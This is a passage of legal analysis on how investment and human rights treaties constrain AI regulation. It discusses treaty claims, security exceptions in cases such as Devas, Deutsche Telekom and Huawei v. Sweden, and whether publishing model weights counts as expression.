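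### Is there an investment in the state's territory?

A data centre easily qualifies as an investment under most treaties, which define the term broadly enough to include buildings, companies, shares, contracts and permits. If the case goes to ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, many tribunals also ask whether the investor committed money or other assets, took a risk, stayed for some time and contributed to the local economy, all of which a company does when it builds a data centre.

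Even a small local subsidiary also counts as an investment. In a case against the Philippines, a tribunal accepted a Swiss inspection company's claim although it did most of the work abroad, partly because its local office coordinated the operation. But a sales office may be worth very little compared with the model it sells, and it is uncertain whether the company could also recover what its parent lost abroad. When Mexico taxed soft drinks made with corn syrup, one tribunal refused to compensate American investors for lost exports to Mexico, while another included those losses in its award.

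A developer that serves its model from abroad, with no local presence, would probably fail at this stage. The Canadian drug maker Apotex made its products in Canada and sold them in the United States, and a tribunal held that this was trade and not investment. Lightfoot and colleagues think local users and revenue could help link a digital business to a country. That seems optimistic for a company with nothing else there, since every exporter has customers and revenue in the countries it sells to.

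*Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (Eftekhar, 2026) suggests that a provider may become an investor if the state makes it obtain a licence or install local servers. A government that requires local servers in order to inspect them may therefore give foreign developers a new right to sue.

### How claims against ordinary regulation have ended

| Case | What the state did | Sum claimed | Result |
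|---|---|---|---|
| *Methanex v. United States* (2005) | California banned a petrol additive that had contaminated groundwater. The Canadian claimant made methanol, one of its ingredients | About $970 million | The claim failed, and Methanex had to pay about $4 million in costs |
| *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia* (2015) | Australia required plain cigarette packets | About A$4 billion | The tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse, without judging the law |
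| *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) | Uruguay required health warnings on 80% of cigarette packets and allowed only one variant of each brand | About $22 million | The claim failed, and the company had to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs |
| *Eli Lilly v. Canada* (2017) | Canadian courts cancelled two drug patents because the company had not shown the promised uses when it applied | C$500 million | The claim failed |
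| *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021 and 2024) | Colombia banned mining in high mountain wetlands, where the Canadian claimant had a gold concession | About $700 million | Colombia breached the treaty but owed no damages |

None of these investors received any money, but investors have won about 29% of concluded treaty cases, according to UNCTAD's *Investor–State arbitration under investment laws* (2025). States have won about 38%, and many of the rest were settled. Investors who won received about 35% of what they had claimed.

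### Did the state treat the company fairly?

Fair and equitable treatment protects investors against arbitrary, discriminatory or unforeseeable state conduct. Almost 95% of investment treaties include it in some form. Some treaties, such as the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, limit it to the minimum standard of customary international law, where a breach is harder for an investor to prove.

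Eftekhar argues that a developer could use this standard if it invested in a country with no AI law and the country later adopted a strict one. The developer would say it had legitimately expected stable rules. Such a claim looks weak after the Uruguayan case. The tribunal held that investors must expect general laws to change unless the state has made them a specific commitment, and that tobacco companies in particular should have expected tighter rules. Frontier developers have spent years telling governments that their models could be dangerous, so they would struggle to argue that they did not expect regulation.

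One arbitrator dissented in part, arguing that the rule allowing only one variant of each brand was arbitrary because Uruguay had adopted it with little study. A state that chose a compute threshold without recording its reasons might face the same criticism.

Eli Lilly complained that Canadian courts had suddenly adopted a stricter test for patents, but the tribunal found that the test had developed gradually over several years. A regulator that tightens its safety tests in published steps could make a similar defence.

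Specific promises create a much greater risk. Spain offered wind and solar companies generous fixed prices in 2007 and withdrew them after the financial crisis. It has faced more than fifty claims, and investors have won most of the awards. According to *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), an alert to investors from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, tribunals were more willing to side with Spain when an investor had relied only on general legislation than when it had an assurance about its own plant. Governments that want AI data centres often give such assurances about tax, electricity and permits.

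### Did a local competitor get better treatment?

National treatment in an investment treaty requires a state to treat foreign investors no less favorably than domestic investors "in like circumstances". In 2000 a tribunal held that Canada had breached this duty by stopping exports of toxic waste that an American company had planned to treat in Ohio. The tribunal found that Canada had done this largely to keep the work for Canadian companies.

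Methanex argued that California's ban on MTBE, a fuel additive made from methanol, favoured domestic producers of ethanol, a competing additive. The tribunal compared Methanex with American methanol producers, which the ban had hurt in the same way. WTO panels, by contrast, usually ask which products compete. Under the *Methanex* approach, a state could defend a rule for frontier models by pointing to one domestic company with a similar model and the same burden, even if smaller domestic rivals benefited.

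A current dispute shows how a technology company's investors might argue discrimination. In November 2025 Coupang, an American-listed company that runs South Korea's largest online shop, disclosed a breach involving about 33 million customer accounts. In their *Notice of Intent to Bring Arbitration Claims Against the Republic of Korea* (2026), Greenoaks and Altimeter, two of its American shareholders, allege that Korea used the breach as a pretext to help Coupang's competitors. They compare a fine of over $100 million that Coupang received in 2024 for favouring its own products in search results with a $23 million fine on its Korean competitor Naver for similar conduct. These are allegations, and the companies' sales or conduct might explain the difference. An AI regulator that fines a foreign developer far more than a domestic one should record its reasons.

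### Did the state destroy the investment?

Indirect expropriation means that a measure destroys an investment's value without taking title to it. Tribunals usually require a "substantial deprivation" that is more than brief. Philip Morris withdrew seven of its thirteen cigarette varieties from sale in Uruguay, but the rest of the business survived, so the tribunal found no expropriation.

A ban on a model could do more damage to a subsidiary that sells only that model. But according to the tribunal in *Methanex*, a non-discriminatory regulation made for a public purpose and with due process is not expropriation, unless the state had specifically promised the investor not to regulate in that way. Many later tribunals have used similar reasoning. Lightfoot and colleagues think claims are unlikely to succeed when a state restricts a new technology because of real risks to its citizens.

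Foreign shareholders in American AI developers could also claim compensation from the United States. After the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models, a Singaporean fund with shares in the company could in principle have claimed under the trade agreement between Singapore and the United States. But the order lasted only eighteen days and left Anthropic's other models on sale, so an expropriation claim would almost certainly have failed.

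Eftekhar also suggests that a duty to disclose algorithms could be an indirect expropriation. As under TRIPS, a duty to publish them would be much harder to defend than a duty to disclose them confidentially to a regulator, because confidential disclosure preserves the value of the company's secrets. In a pending case, the shareholders of Geophysical Service, a company that mapped the seabed, claim that Canada released the company's survey data without paying for it. The case may show whether data is a protected investment, a question no published award has decided.

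### Did the state force the company to hand over technology?

Most older investment treaties have no rules on technology transfer, but some newer ones forbid states to make it a condition of investing. Lightfoot and colleagues think a state might breach such a clause if it required access to a foreign AI system's model or algorithm before approving the system.

Treaty bans on forced technology transfer, as usually worded, probably do not cover confidential disclosure to a regulator. The draft investment agreement between the EU and China bans forced transfers "to a natural person or an enterprise" in the state's territory. A safety regulator is neither, though a state-owned AI company would be an enterprise. The CPTPP also exempts disclosure requirements that are consistent with the TRIPS rules on trade secrets.

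Investment treaties may restrict how a state funds safety research. Canada required offshore oil companies to spend part of their revenue on research and development in one province, and a tribunal found that this breached the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) because it made them buy local services. A law that made AI developers pay for safety research at local universities could face the same objection. Taxing developers and spending the revenue on research would probably carry less legal risk.

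### Can a state regulate and still have to pay?

Under GATT, a measure that meets the conditions of an exception is lawful, and the state owes no compensation. *Eco Oro* suggests that under investment treaties, a state may owe compensation even when an exception applies.

Eco Oro had a concession for a gold project in the Santurbán wetlands, which supply water to nearby cities. Colombia restricted mining there but took years to settle the boundaries of the protected area, and in 2016 its constitutional court struck down an exemption for existing projects. The tribunal found no expropriation, because Colombia had acted in good faith to protect the environment. But a majority held that Colombia's inconsistent conduct had breached the minimum standard of treatment owed to foreign investors.

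Colombia relied on an exception in its trade agreement with Canada, under which nothing in the investment chapter prevents a state from adopting measures necessary to protect life or the environment. The majority of the tribunal read the exception as allowing a state to adopt such a measure but not removing its duty to compensate the investor. Canada, the investor's home state, had argued against this reading. Many lawyers have criticised the ruling because an exception is of little use if the state must still pay the same compensation. In 2024 the tribunal awarded Eco Oro nothing because the company had not proved its loss.

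Other tribunals need not follow this reading, but a state can no longer assume that a clause copied from GATT will protect it from damages. McLaughlin (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law*, argues that existing exceptions are too narrow for many of the concerns behind AI rules, and that judging those rules under the treaties is unpredictable. National security exceptions, which Chinese technology companies are now testing in several cases, raise further problems.

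### Which companies can sue which states?

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a state's exposure depends largely on its treaties with those two countries.

| Host state | Can an American investor bring a treaty claim? | Can a Chinese investor? |
|---|---|---|
| EU members | Against nine, all in central and eastern Europe, such as Poland and Romania | Against all except Ireland |
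| United Kingdom | No | Yes, but only over the amount owed for an expropriation |
| Canada | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | No | Yes, but on few grounds |
| India | No | Not for new investments |
| United States | Not applicable | No |
| China | No | Not applicable |

American developers have no direct claim under investment treaties against most of the large democracies that might regulate them. They could once sue Canada under NAFTA, but its replacement, the USMCA, removed that right. Chinese companies have wider treaty coverage, though many of China's older treaties allow arbitration only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation.

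Some of the largest American projects are also in countries that have no investment treaty in force with the United States. Quinn Emanuel mentions Microsoft's $15.2 billion investment in the United Arab Emirates, Google's $15 billion AI hub in India and a planned xAI facility in Saudi Arabia.

In the EU, it is also unclear whom a company should sue. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but the treaties in the table bind member states. In 2012 a tribunal held that Hungary was not responsible for ending a power contract when a binding Commission decision required it to. If a Chinese developer sued Germany over losses caused by an order from the Commission's AI Office, a tribunal might likewise find that Germany was not responsible.

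A company that no investment treaty covers directly can sometimes gain protection by investing through a third country. The United States is not in the CPTPP, but Singapore and Japan are. If an American developer owned its Japanese data centre through a Singaporean subsidiary, the subsidiary could claim against Japan. The subsidiary would need real business activity in Singapore, because the CPTPP lets a state refuse protection to a shell company owned by an investor from a non-member country. American technology companies often run their European business from Ireland, but an Irish subsidiary would not help much, because Ireland has hardly any investment treaties.

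A company that restructures to gain a treaty's protection also has to do so early. Philip Morris had long owned its Australian business through Switzerland. In February 2011, ten months after Australia announced plain packaging for cigarettes, it moved the business under its company in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia. It gave notice of a claim four months later. The tribunal held that restructuring to gain treaty protection is an abuse of process if a specific dispute is already foreseeable. General talk about regulating AI would probably not make a dispute foreseeable, but a published bill that set a threshold the company was about to cross might.

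Some states also consent to arbitration in their own investment laws. UNCTAD counts 132 investment laws in force, and about 17% of them give explicit or implied consent in advance. The mining company Pac Rim used this route against El Salvador, which had refused it a permit for a gold mine. Pac Rim had first moved a holding company to Nevada to claim under a trade agreement, but that claim failed because the holding company had no real business there. The tribunal then heard the case under El Salvador's investment law. Pac Rim, which had sought over $314 million, lost because it had not met the legal requirements for the concession.

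### A permission revoked after two years

Suppose Chile allows an American developer to build a $3 billion data centre for its largest model and to run the model there. Two years later, tests show that the model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and Chile revokes permission to run it. The developer claims compensation under the trade agreement between Chile and the United States.

The data centre, the local company and probably the permission are protected investments. But each claimant needs its own treaty rights. If a fund from a country without an investment treaty with Chile owns the building and leases it to the developer, the fund may have no claim even if it bears most of the loss.

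Expropriation would be hard to prove. The developer could run a safer model in the same building or rent out the computers, so it would lose only one use of its investment. The agreement also treats non-discriminatory rules to protect public health and safety as expropriation only in rare circumstances.

The claim would therefore depend mainly on whether Chile treated the developer fairly, and the agreement ties that standard to the minimum treatment required by customary international law. The developer's best evidence would be a written promise. If Chile had approved only the building's design and power supply, it would have promised nothing about future safety rules. The developer would have a much better case if an authorized minister had written that it could run the model for fifteen years. Even then, Chile could argue that nobody would read such a letter as covering a model that helps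 people make viruses.

How Chile revoked the permission would matter too. In 2011, after violent protests, Peru cancelled a decree that the Canadian company Bear Creek needed for a silver mine, without hearing the company first. A tribunal ruled that this was an indirect expropriation. In another case, Ontario paused offshore wind projects to study their effects, although it had a contract with the American company Windstream. The tribunal accepted that the science was uncertain but found that Ontario had done little to resolve it and had left the company in limbo. Canada had to pay C$25.2 million.

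Chile would therefore be in a strong position if it showed the developer the main results, let the developer reply, and offered to retest the model once it had been fixed. Its position would be weak if it suspended the permission pending further study but did no such study, or if it let a Chilean company run an equally dangerous model.

Damages could still be much lower than the developer's claim. Bear Creek asked for $522 million and received $18.2 million, because its mine was at such an early stage that the tribunal awarded only what the company had spent. A finished data centre with paying customers would give a tribunal more evidence of future profits. But Chile could argue that the tribunal should deduct the remaining value of the building and chips, and that a model that can't be run safely would have earned no lawful profits.

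### Does the threat of arbitration deter regulation?

Critics of investment treaties warn of "regulatory chill", in which governments weaken or abandon rules because they fear a claim. In 1997 Canada banned imports of a petrol additive called MMT, and its American maker, Ethyl, claimed $251 million under NAFTA. A year later Canada withdrew the ban and paid Ethyl $13 million. Canada had also just lost a case that some of its provinces brought under a domestic trade agreement, so the NAFTA claim was probably only part of the reason for the withdrawal.

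The evidence of delay is clearer for tobacco. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would introduce plain packaging but would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's law. Its parliament passed the law in September 2016, after Philip Morris had lost its arbitrations against Australia and Uruguay. Uruguay considered weakening its rules when Philip Morris sued, and fought the case with money from Michael Bloomberg's foundation. But Ireland and the United Kingdom passed plain packaging laws in early 2015, before either case was decided.

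Studies of officials have reached different conclusions about whether investment treaties deter regulation. Christine Côté's 2014 doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics found no observable chill in health, safety and environmental regulation, and reported that many Canadian regulators knew little about investment treaties. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott interviewed officials and others involved in environmental policy in Ontario, and concluded in 2016 that ministries had changed their decision-making to account for trade concerns, including investor claims. Both findings could be true, since a ministry's lawyers may remove a risky clause before most of its staff hear of it. Any chill is also hard to measure, because researchers cannot easily count rules that nobody proposed.

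Recent disputes with technology companies do not settle the question. In December 2019, Uber threatened to bring a claim against Colombia over an order to stop its service. A few months later, a Colombian court revoked the order, and Uber did not file for arbitration. Lightfoot and colleagues do not show that the threat influenced the court.

South Korea did not back down when Coupang's investors threatened it with arbitration. The first notice started a 90-day period for a settlement, according to Axios' *U.S. investors sue South Korea over Coupang "discrimination"* (2026), and five investors had given notice by February, according to Financial News' *Three More Coupang Shareholders File ISDS Notices of Intent* (2026). Lee's *Coupang's Korean dominance* (2026) reports that Korea's privacy regulator fined Coupang a record 624.7 billion won in June. The fine was well below the $800 million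 that the investors' notice had mentioned as possible, but there is no evidence that the threatened claims reduced it. The competition regulator's chairman has said it will keep enforcing the law regardless of a company's nationality. Lee's *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks* (2026) describes how the dispute has complicated Korea's negotiations with Washington, and this may worry the Korean government more than an arbitration.

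According to UNCTAD, a state spends about $5.7 million on average to defend a case, even if it wins. South Korea can afford that, but a small country with one large foreign data centre and a handful of AI officials might decide that a safety rule is not worth the risk.

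## How have tribunals treated technology bans made for security reasons?

States that exclude foreign technology companies often cite national security. WTO agreements have a security exception, but according to Wolters Kluwer's *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors*, only a minority of investment treaties do. Lightfoot and colleagues list security bans among the recurring causes of claims by technology companies, and say those companies' claims have had mixed results so far.

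| Security clause | Example | What the tribunal decides |
|---|---|---|
| The state judges for itself | United States–South Korea (2007): measures a state "considers necessary" for its essential security | Almost nothing. Under a footnote, the tribunal must find that the clause applies once the state invokes it |
| The tribunal reviews the state's judgment | India–Germany (1995): restrictions "to the extent necessary" to protect essential security | Whether the restriction was necessary |
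| None | China–Sweden (1982) | Whether the state breached the treaty, and then whether the customary defence of necessity excuses it |

Most self-judging clauses lack a footnote like the Korean one, and many lawyers think that without one a tribunal may still check whether the state acted in good faith.

*Huawei Strikes Back* (Du, 2022) counts at least sixteen security-related investment cases that tribunals have examined. Ten were against Argentina, mostly over its actions during its 2001 financial crisis, so they offer limited guidance on technology.

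### When the treaty has no security clause

Even if a treaty has no security clause, a state can argue that its security concerns show it did not breach the treaty, for example because a ban that responds to a real threat is not arbitrary. If the tribunal still finds a breach, the state can plead necessity under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. It must show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that the action did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A state that helped to cause the danger cannot use this defence.

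States rarely meet these conditions. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on a dam it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that the danger was too uncertain and that Hungary had other ways to deal with it. The court added that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain to happen, but few forecasts about AI are that certain.

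In the Argentine cases, the outcome depended heavily on the arbitrators. In 2005 one tribunal rejected Argentina's necessity defence because the country had other options and had contributed to the crisis. A year later another tribunal, applying the same treaty to the same crisis, excused Argentina's conduct over a period of about seventeen months, mainly under the treaty's security clause.

A government that banned an AI model to protect its power grid would probably fail the "only way" condition if it could have kept the model out of the grid while allowing other uses. Even if the defence succeeded, the government might still have to pay for the loss it caused, because the Commission left open whether a state that acts out of necessity owes compensation.

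### One cancelled contract, two awards

In 2005 Antrix, a company wholly owned by the Indian state, agreed to lease satellite capacity to Devas, an Indian start-up that planned to sell mobile broadband. The lease covered part of the S-band, a range of radio frequencies. In February 2011 the government had the contract cancelled. It said it needed the frequencies for the armed forces and paramilitary police, but also for railways and other public services. Foreign shareholders in Devas brought two claims.

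| | *Devas v. India* | *Deutsche Telekom v. India* |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | Three Mauritian companies with over a third of Devas | The German telecoms company, with about a fifth |
| What the treaty's security clause covers | Action "directed to" protecting essential security | Restrictions "to the extent necessary" to protect it |
| Ruling on security | The clause covered 60% of the spectrum (2016) | The defence failed (2017) |
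| Damages, before interest (2020) | $111 million | $93 million |

The majority in *Devas* thought that "directed to" in the treaty's security clause set a less strict test than "necessary" would. India did not have to prove that it had no alternative, and the majority gave it wide deference on what its forces needed. But the majority did not count railways and public utilities as essential security interests. It estimated that India could reasonably reserve up to 60% of the spectrum for security, and treated the loss of the other 40% as an expropriation. One arbitrator disagreed with this use of the clause.

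*National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, an alert from the law firm White & Case, describes the 60% as the part of the termination motivated by security. However, the tribunal reached that figure by dividing up the spectrum, which is easier to apportion than a government's motives. The investors received 40% of their shares' value. Without the deduction, they would have received about $278 million.

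The tribunal in Deutsche Telekom's case had to decide whether India's cancellation of the contract was "necessary". It found that India had mixed military needs with civilian ones and had not shown that meeting the military needs required cancelling the whole contract. The tribunal therefore did not reduce the compensation India owed, and Deutsche Telekom received almost as much as the Mauritian companies, although its stake was much smaller.

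The wording of the two treaties explains part of the difference. The tribunals also disagreed about what to do when a state has a real security interest but kept poor records of how it weighed that interest. The *Devas* majority made an estimate on India's behalf, while the other tribunal counted the poor records against India.

### Deference to a security review

Global Telecom, an Egyptian company, helped launch a Canadian mobile operator when Canadian law barred foreigners from controlling one. It held most of its stake in non-voting shares. After Canada relaxed the law in 2012, the company applied to convert them into voting shares, but a national security review prevented the conversion. In 2020 a tribunal rejected all of the company's claims. White & Case notes that the tribunal showed "significant deference" to Canada's security decision.

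The tribunal gave this deference when it judged whether Canada had treated Global Telecom fairly, so a state might get the same deference under a treaty with no security clause. But Canada had an easier case than India. Canada's review followed a procedure already in its investment law and kept the company from gaining control it had never had, whereas India took back capacity it had already leased out.

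### Huawei v. Sweden

The pending case that most resembles an AI ban concerns Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. In April 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator invited mobile operators to bid for 5G frequencies, and in May it told them that the security authorities had not excluded any supplier. In October it barred the operators from installing Huawei or ZTE products in the central functions of the new networks, and gave them until 1 January 2025 to remove any already there. The 5G licences run until the end of 2045.

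The regulator acted on reports from the Swedish security police and armed forces. Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) states that the operators had four days to comment on these reports, and that Huawei was not shown them or heard before the decision. Huawei also complains in the request that the decision identified no specific threat and found only that the products "may harm Sweden's security". Huawei challenged the ban in the Swedish courts and lost, most recently on appeal, according to TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network*.

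Huawei is suing under China's first investment treaty, signed with Sweden in 1982. A 2004 amendment gives investors the right to go to arbitration. Huawei makes three claims:

- **Unfair treatment.** The ban was arbitrary and disproportionate, contradicted what the regulator had said in May, and came without a hearing.
- **Expropriation.** The ban destroyed the value of Huawei's Swedish business without compensation.
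- **Discrimination.** The ban favoured Swedish companies. The treaty has no national treatment clause, so Huawei relies on its most-favoured-nation clause to borrow one from Sweden's treaty with Hong Kong.

It estimates its lost revenue at 5.2 billion kronor (about €520 million) for 2021 to 2025 alone.

On discrimination, Huawei argues that the ban in effect gave its Swedish competitor Ericsson a monopoly at home. That seems overstated, since the announcement Huawei cites shows two operators choosing both Ericsson and the Finnish company Nokia. Huawei also points out that Ericsson's chief executive criticised the ban. This may help Sweden more than Huawei, because a government that wanted to protect Ericsson would probably not have acted against the company's wishes.

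Sweden's first defence is that Huawei had no protected investment, because it owned its Swedish subsidiary through a Dutch company and had no right to supply 5G networks. Sweden asked the tribunal to decide these points before the rest of the case, but the tribunal refused in ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023). It saw nothing in the treaty's text that required direct ownership, and thought the question about 5G rights overlapped with the main dispute. The decision was procedural, so Sweden could still win on either point.

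Sweden also argues that its ban was consistent with the EU's "toolbox" of recommended 5G security measures. Huawei replies that the ban went against the toolbox, and the two sides disagree about what other EU countries' milder approaches show. The European Commission asked to intervene. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024) allowed it to file twenty pages on EU security policy, but nothing on how much freedom EU law leaves member states to judge their own security. The tribunal said that how much deference it owes Sweden is a question of international law, not EU law. A European state that bans an AI model on the Commission's advice should therefore expect to defend the decision on its own merits.

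Du expects Huawei to face an "uphill battle", and the deference in the Canadian case supports that view. Huawei's procedural complaints look stronger than its challenge to the security judgment, because a tribunal can check whether a regulator heard a company without assessing Chinese espionage. The president of Huawei's tribunal, Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, also presided over Deutsche Telekom's case against India, where the state's thin record counted against it.

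The tribunal heard the case in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) scheduled further written arguments from each side for March and May 2025, and submissions on costs for June. No award appears to be public two years after the hearing, and UNCTAD's *Sweden*, a list of cases involving the country and its investors, shows the case as pending. Other governments have reason to watch it. According to White & Case, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and Poland have also restricted Huawei's role in 5G, and the company threatened most of the four states, counting Sweden, with arbitration.

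### Three newer disputes

White & Case's alert, which covers events up to about April 2026, describes three more disputes with technology companies or their investors.

| Dispute | What the state did | Last step reported in the alert | How the treaty deals with security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingtech and the Netherlands | In September 2025 it used an emergency law against Nexperia, Wingtech's Dutch chipmaker, alleging improper transfers of assets, money and intellectual property | Notice of dispute; most of the shares are in a trust during Dutch court proceedings | It appears to have no security clause |
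| Hikvision and Canada | In June 2025 it ordered the Chinese camera maker to close its Canadian business | A challenge in Canada's Federal Court and a threat of arbitration | It has a security clause, and keeps some security reviews out of arbitration |
| Coupang's investors and South Korea | It investigated the online retailer after a data breach, allegedly more harshly than Korean and Chinese companies | Notices of dispute | The tribunal must accept the security clause if Korea invokes it |

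It is unclear whether Wingtech or Hikvision has since begun an arbitration. Coupang's investors have been free to file since the spring.

The Dutch government suspended its order against Nexperia in November 2025, after China blocked exports of the company's chips and carmakers began to run short. The court's measures stayed in place. China's export block got a result within weeks, while Huawei is still waiting almost five years after filing its claim.

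Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business, citing Chinese laws that could oblige the company to help China's security services. Canada's treaty with China does not allow arbitration of decisions on whether to "permit" an investment after a security review. Hikvision could argue that this exclusion covers new investments and not an order to close an existing business.

South Korea could in theory end the Coupang case by invoking the security clause, but a penalty for a data breach is an unusual security measure. The clause would be more useful if Korea banned an American AI model that helped people make weapons.

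### Excluding a foreign AI model

If Sweden barred power companies and public agencies from using a model made by a Chinese developer with a subsidiary in Stockholm, the developer could sue under the treaty Huawei used. Sweden would again have no security clause to invoke.

Sweden's reason for a ban would need to fit how Swedish customers use the model. White & Case notes that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence work. This is a good reason to keep sensitive data away from a model that runs on the developer's servers, but a poor one if a Swedish power company has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own computers, because the developer then receives no data. In that case, Sweden would need other evidence, such as tests showing that the model writes insecure code when it recognises a Swedish customer.

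The written record should date from before the ban. If Sweden's testers cleared the model in May and its security police objected in October, the government should record what changed. It should also give the developer a summary of the concerns and time to answer. Confidentiality rules might still let the government show the tribunal intelligence that it cannot show the developer, though a state may not want to share it with foreign arbitrators either.

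Mixed motives would be a problem if a minister also said that the ban would help Swedish AI companies. A tribunal that followed *Devas* would try to divide the ban, most naturally by customer. If the ban also covered online shops, the tribunal might excuse the ban on sales to power companies and award damages for lost sales to shops. A tribunal that followed *Deutsche Telekom* might excuse none of the ban. Sweden could reduce this risk by making a separate decision, with its own reasons, for each group of customers.

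Sweden could treat domestic models better if they posed less risk, since national treatment only protects investors in like circumstances. But some companies build products by further training a Chinese model whose weights are public. If Sweden banned the original for hidden flaws but let a Swedish company sell a version that might share them, its security argument would be much weaker. Sweden should also expect questions about American models because, as White & Case points out, a US law called the CLOUD Act can compel American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Sweden could reasonably answer that the United States is an ally, but it should say so in the decision.

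A state can also compensate the company it excludes. When the United Kingdom excluded the Chinese company CGN from the Sizewell C nuclear project in 2022, it paid CGN £100 million, which according to Wolters Kluwer may have avoided a claim for unlawful expropriation. Companies other than the banned one may also have claims. In June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the network operator TDC NET $12 million for having to remove Huawei equipment, according to *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026). TDC NET, a Danish company, won without relying on an investment treaty. Local companies that had built their products on a banned AI model might bring similar claims.

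## What do human rights treaties forbid, and what do they require?

Human rights treaties protect everyone under a state's authority, including its own citizens and companies, while investment treaties protect only foreign investors. A French developer could therefore use a human rights treaty to challenge a French AI law. Human rights treaties can also oblige a state to protect people from danger, which trade and investment treaties rarely do.

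The two most relevant treaties are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), a UN treaty with more than 170 parties, and the European Convention on Human Rights (the European Convention), which binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe. The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, monitors compliance with the Covenant, and the European Court of Human Rights enforces the European Convention.

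| State | Party to the Covenant? | Which of the two bodies can a private person complain to? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, since 1992 | Neither |
| China | No. It signed in 1998 but has not ratified | Neither |
| United Kingdom | Yes | The European Court |
| France and Germany | Yes | Either |
| Canada and South Korea | Yes | The UN committee |
| Japan, India and Israel | Yes | Neither |
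| Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | No | Neither |

The Covenant has little practical effect on American AI rules. When the United States ratified it, the Senate declared that American courts could not apply its main articles without further legislation. A developer there would instead rely on the free speech clause of the US Constitution's First Amendment.

The EU is not a party to either treaty, although all its member states are. A developer that wanted to challenge an order from the Commission's AI Office would go to the EU's own courts in Luxembourg, which apply similar rights under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

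### The test for restricting expression

Article 19 of the Covenant and Article 10 of the European Convention protect the freedom to receive and impart information. A state may restrict this freedom only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves an aim that the treaty lists, and is necessary and proportionate. Lawyers treat the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) as the leading guide to what Article 19 requires, though it does not bind states.

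The law must be precise enough for people to know how to comply, and it may not give officials unlimited discretion. A ban on publishing "unsafe" models would probably fail unless the law or a regulation defined "unsafe". A permitted aim is usually easy to show, since both treaties list national security and the protection of health, though neither lists helping domestic AI companies.

Most disputes are about necessity and proportionality. According to the general comment, a restriction must be capable of achieving its aim and must be the least intrusive way of doing so. The state must specify the threat and show a "direct and immediate connection" between it and the expression. Under human rights law, the state has to justify its choice from the start, whereas at the WTO the complainant has to name a less restrictive alternative.

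The European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities a "margin of appreciation", meaning some room for their own judgment. The UN Human Rights Committee refuses to apply this margin in free expression cases, so the same AI rule could pass before the court and fail before the committee. But the committee accepts complaints only from individuals, so a company would need a researcher or a user to complain.

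The European Court of Human Rights' *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025) applies the test to a technology company. Russia had fined Google billions of roubles for leaving up YouTube videos that, among other things, supported an imprisoned opposition politician or reported on the invasion of Ukraine. Russian courts also ordered Google to restore the account of Tsargrad, a television channel whose owner was under sanctions. The penalty for disobeying started at 100,000 roubles a day and doubled every week. Other Russian broadcasters brought similar claims, and the total penalties passed $16 trillion. Russia left the European Convention in September 2022, but the court could still judge what it had done before then.

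The court found that both the fines and the order breached Article 10. The Russian courts had assumed that departing from the official account was dangerous in itself, without examining whether any of the videos was false or likely to cause harm. The size of the penalties was also likely to make Google censor its users.

An AI regulator that had test results for each model it restricted would avoid the first of these faults. The court objected to heavy penalties combined with vague demands to remove political speech, so its ruling does not make every large fine unlawful. The AI Act's fines of up to 3% of turnover would be much easier to defend if they punished a developer for hiding a failed safety test.

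### Is publishing a model a form of expression?

No human rights tribunal seems to have decided whether model weights are expression. A developer arguing that they are would probably start with *Autronic v. Switzerland*, which the European Court decided in 1990. Autronic sold satellite dishes and wanted to demonstrate them at a trade fair by receiving Soviet television. The Swiss authorities refused to allow this without Soviet consent, and argued that free expression was not at stake because the company cared only about sales. The court held by sixteen votes to two that Article 10 protects profit-seeking companies and covers the means of transmitting information as well as the content.

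The developer could argue that weights are such a means, because users get information from them and researchers publish them to share discoveries. It could also cite American cases such as *Junger v. Daley*, in which a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the source code of encryption software is protected speech because programmers use code to exchange ideas.

The state would reply that nobody reads weights, and that a file which can write malware is more like a machine than a book. The two dissenting judges in *Autronic* thought that Article 10 requires some link between the person and the information, and that the company did not care what the Soviet programmes contained. A developer that publishes weights likewise does not choose what strangers will use the model to write. Another American appeals court accepted in 2001 that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order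 against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

The European Court reads Article 10 broadly, so it would probably treat a ban on publishing weights as a restriction on expression. It could then consider what the weights can do when deciding whether the ban was justified. A ban on publishing research papers or readable code would be harder to defend.

### A model's answers and the people who read them

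Both treaties protect people, and the European Convention also protects companies. A chatbot is neither, so it has no rights of its own, but its developer might. In the Google case, the European Court of Human Rights recognised a company's right to decide what it is prepared to host. McGonagle, a media law scholar, describes platforms' free expression rights as an emerging theme in the court's rulings. A law that made chatbots repeat the government's account of a war would probably violate the developer's rights in the same way.

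The court also said in that case that companies using algorithms to manage or select content have duties of care, and that these duties may grow with the size of the audience. A developer shapes its model's answers far more than YouTube shapes a video, so it may have a stronger claim to free expression than YouTube, and heavier duties.

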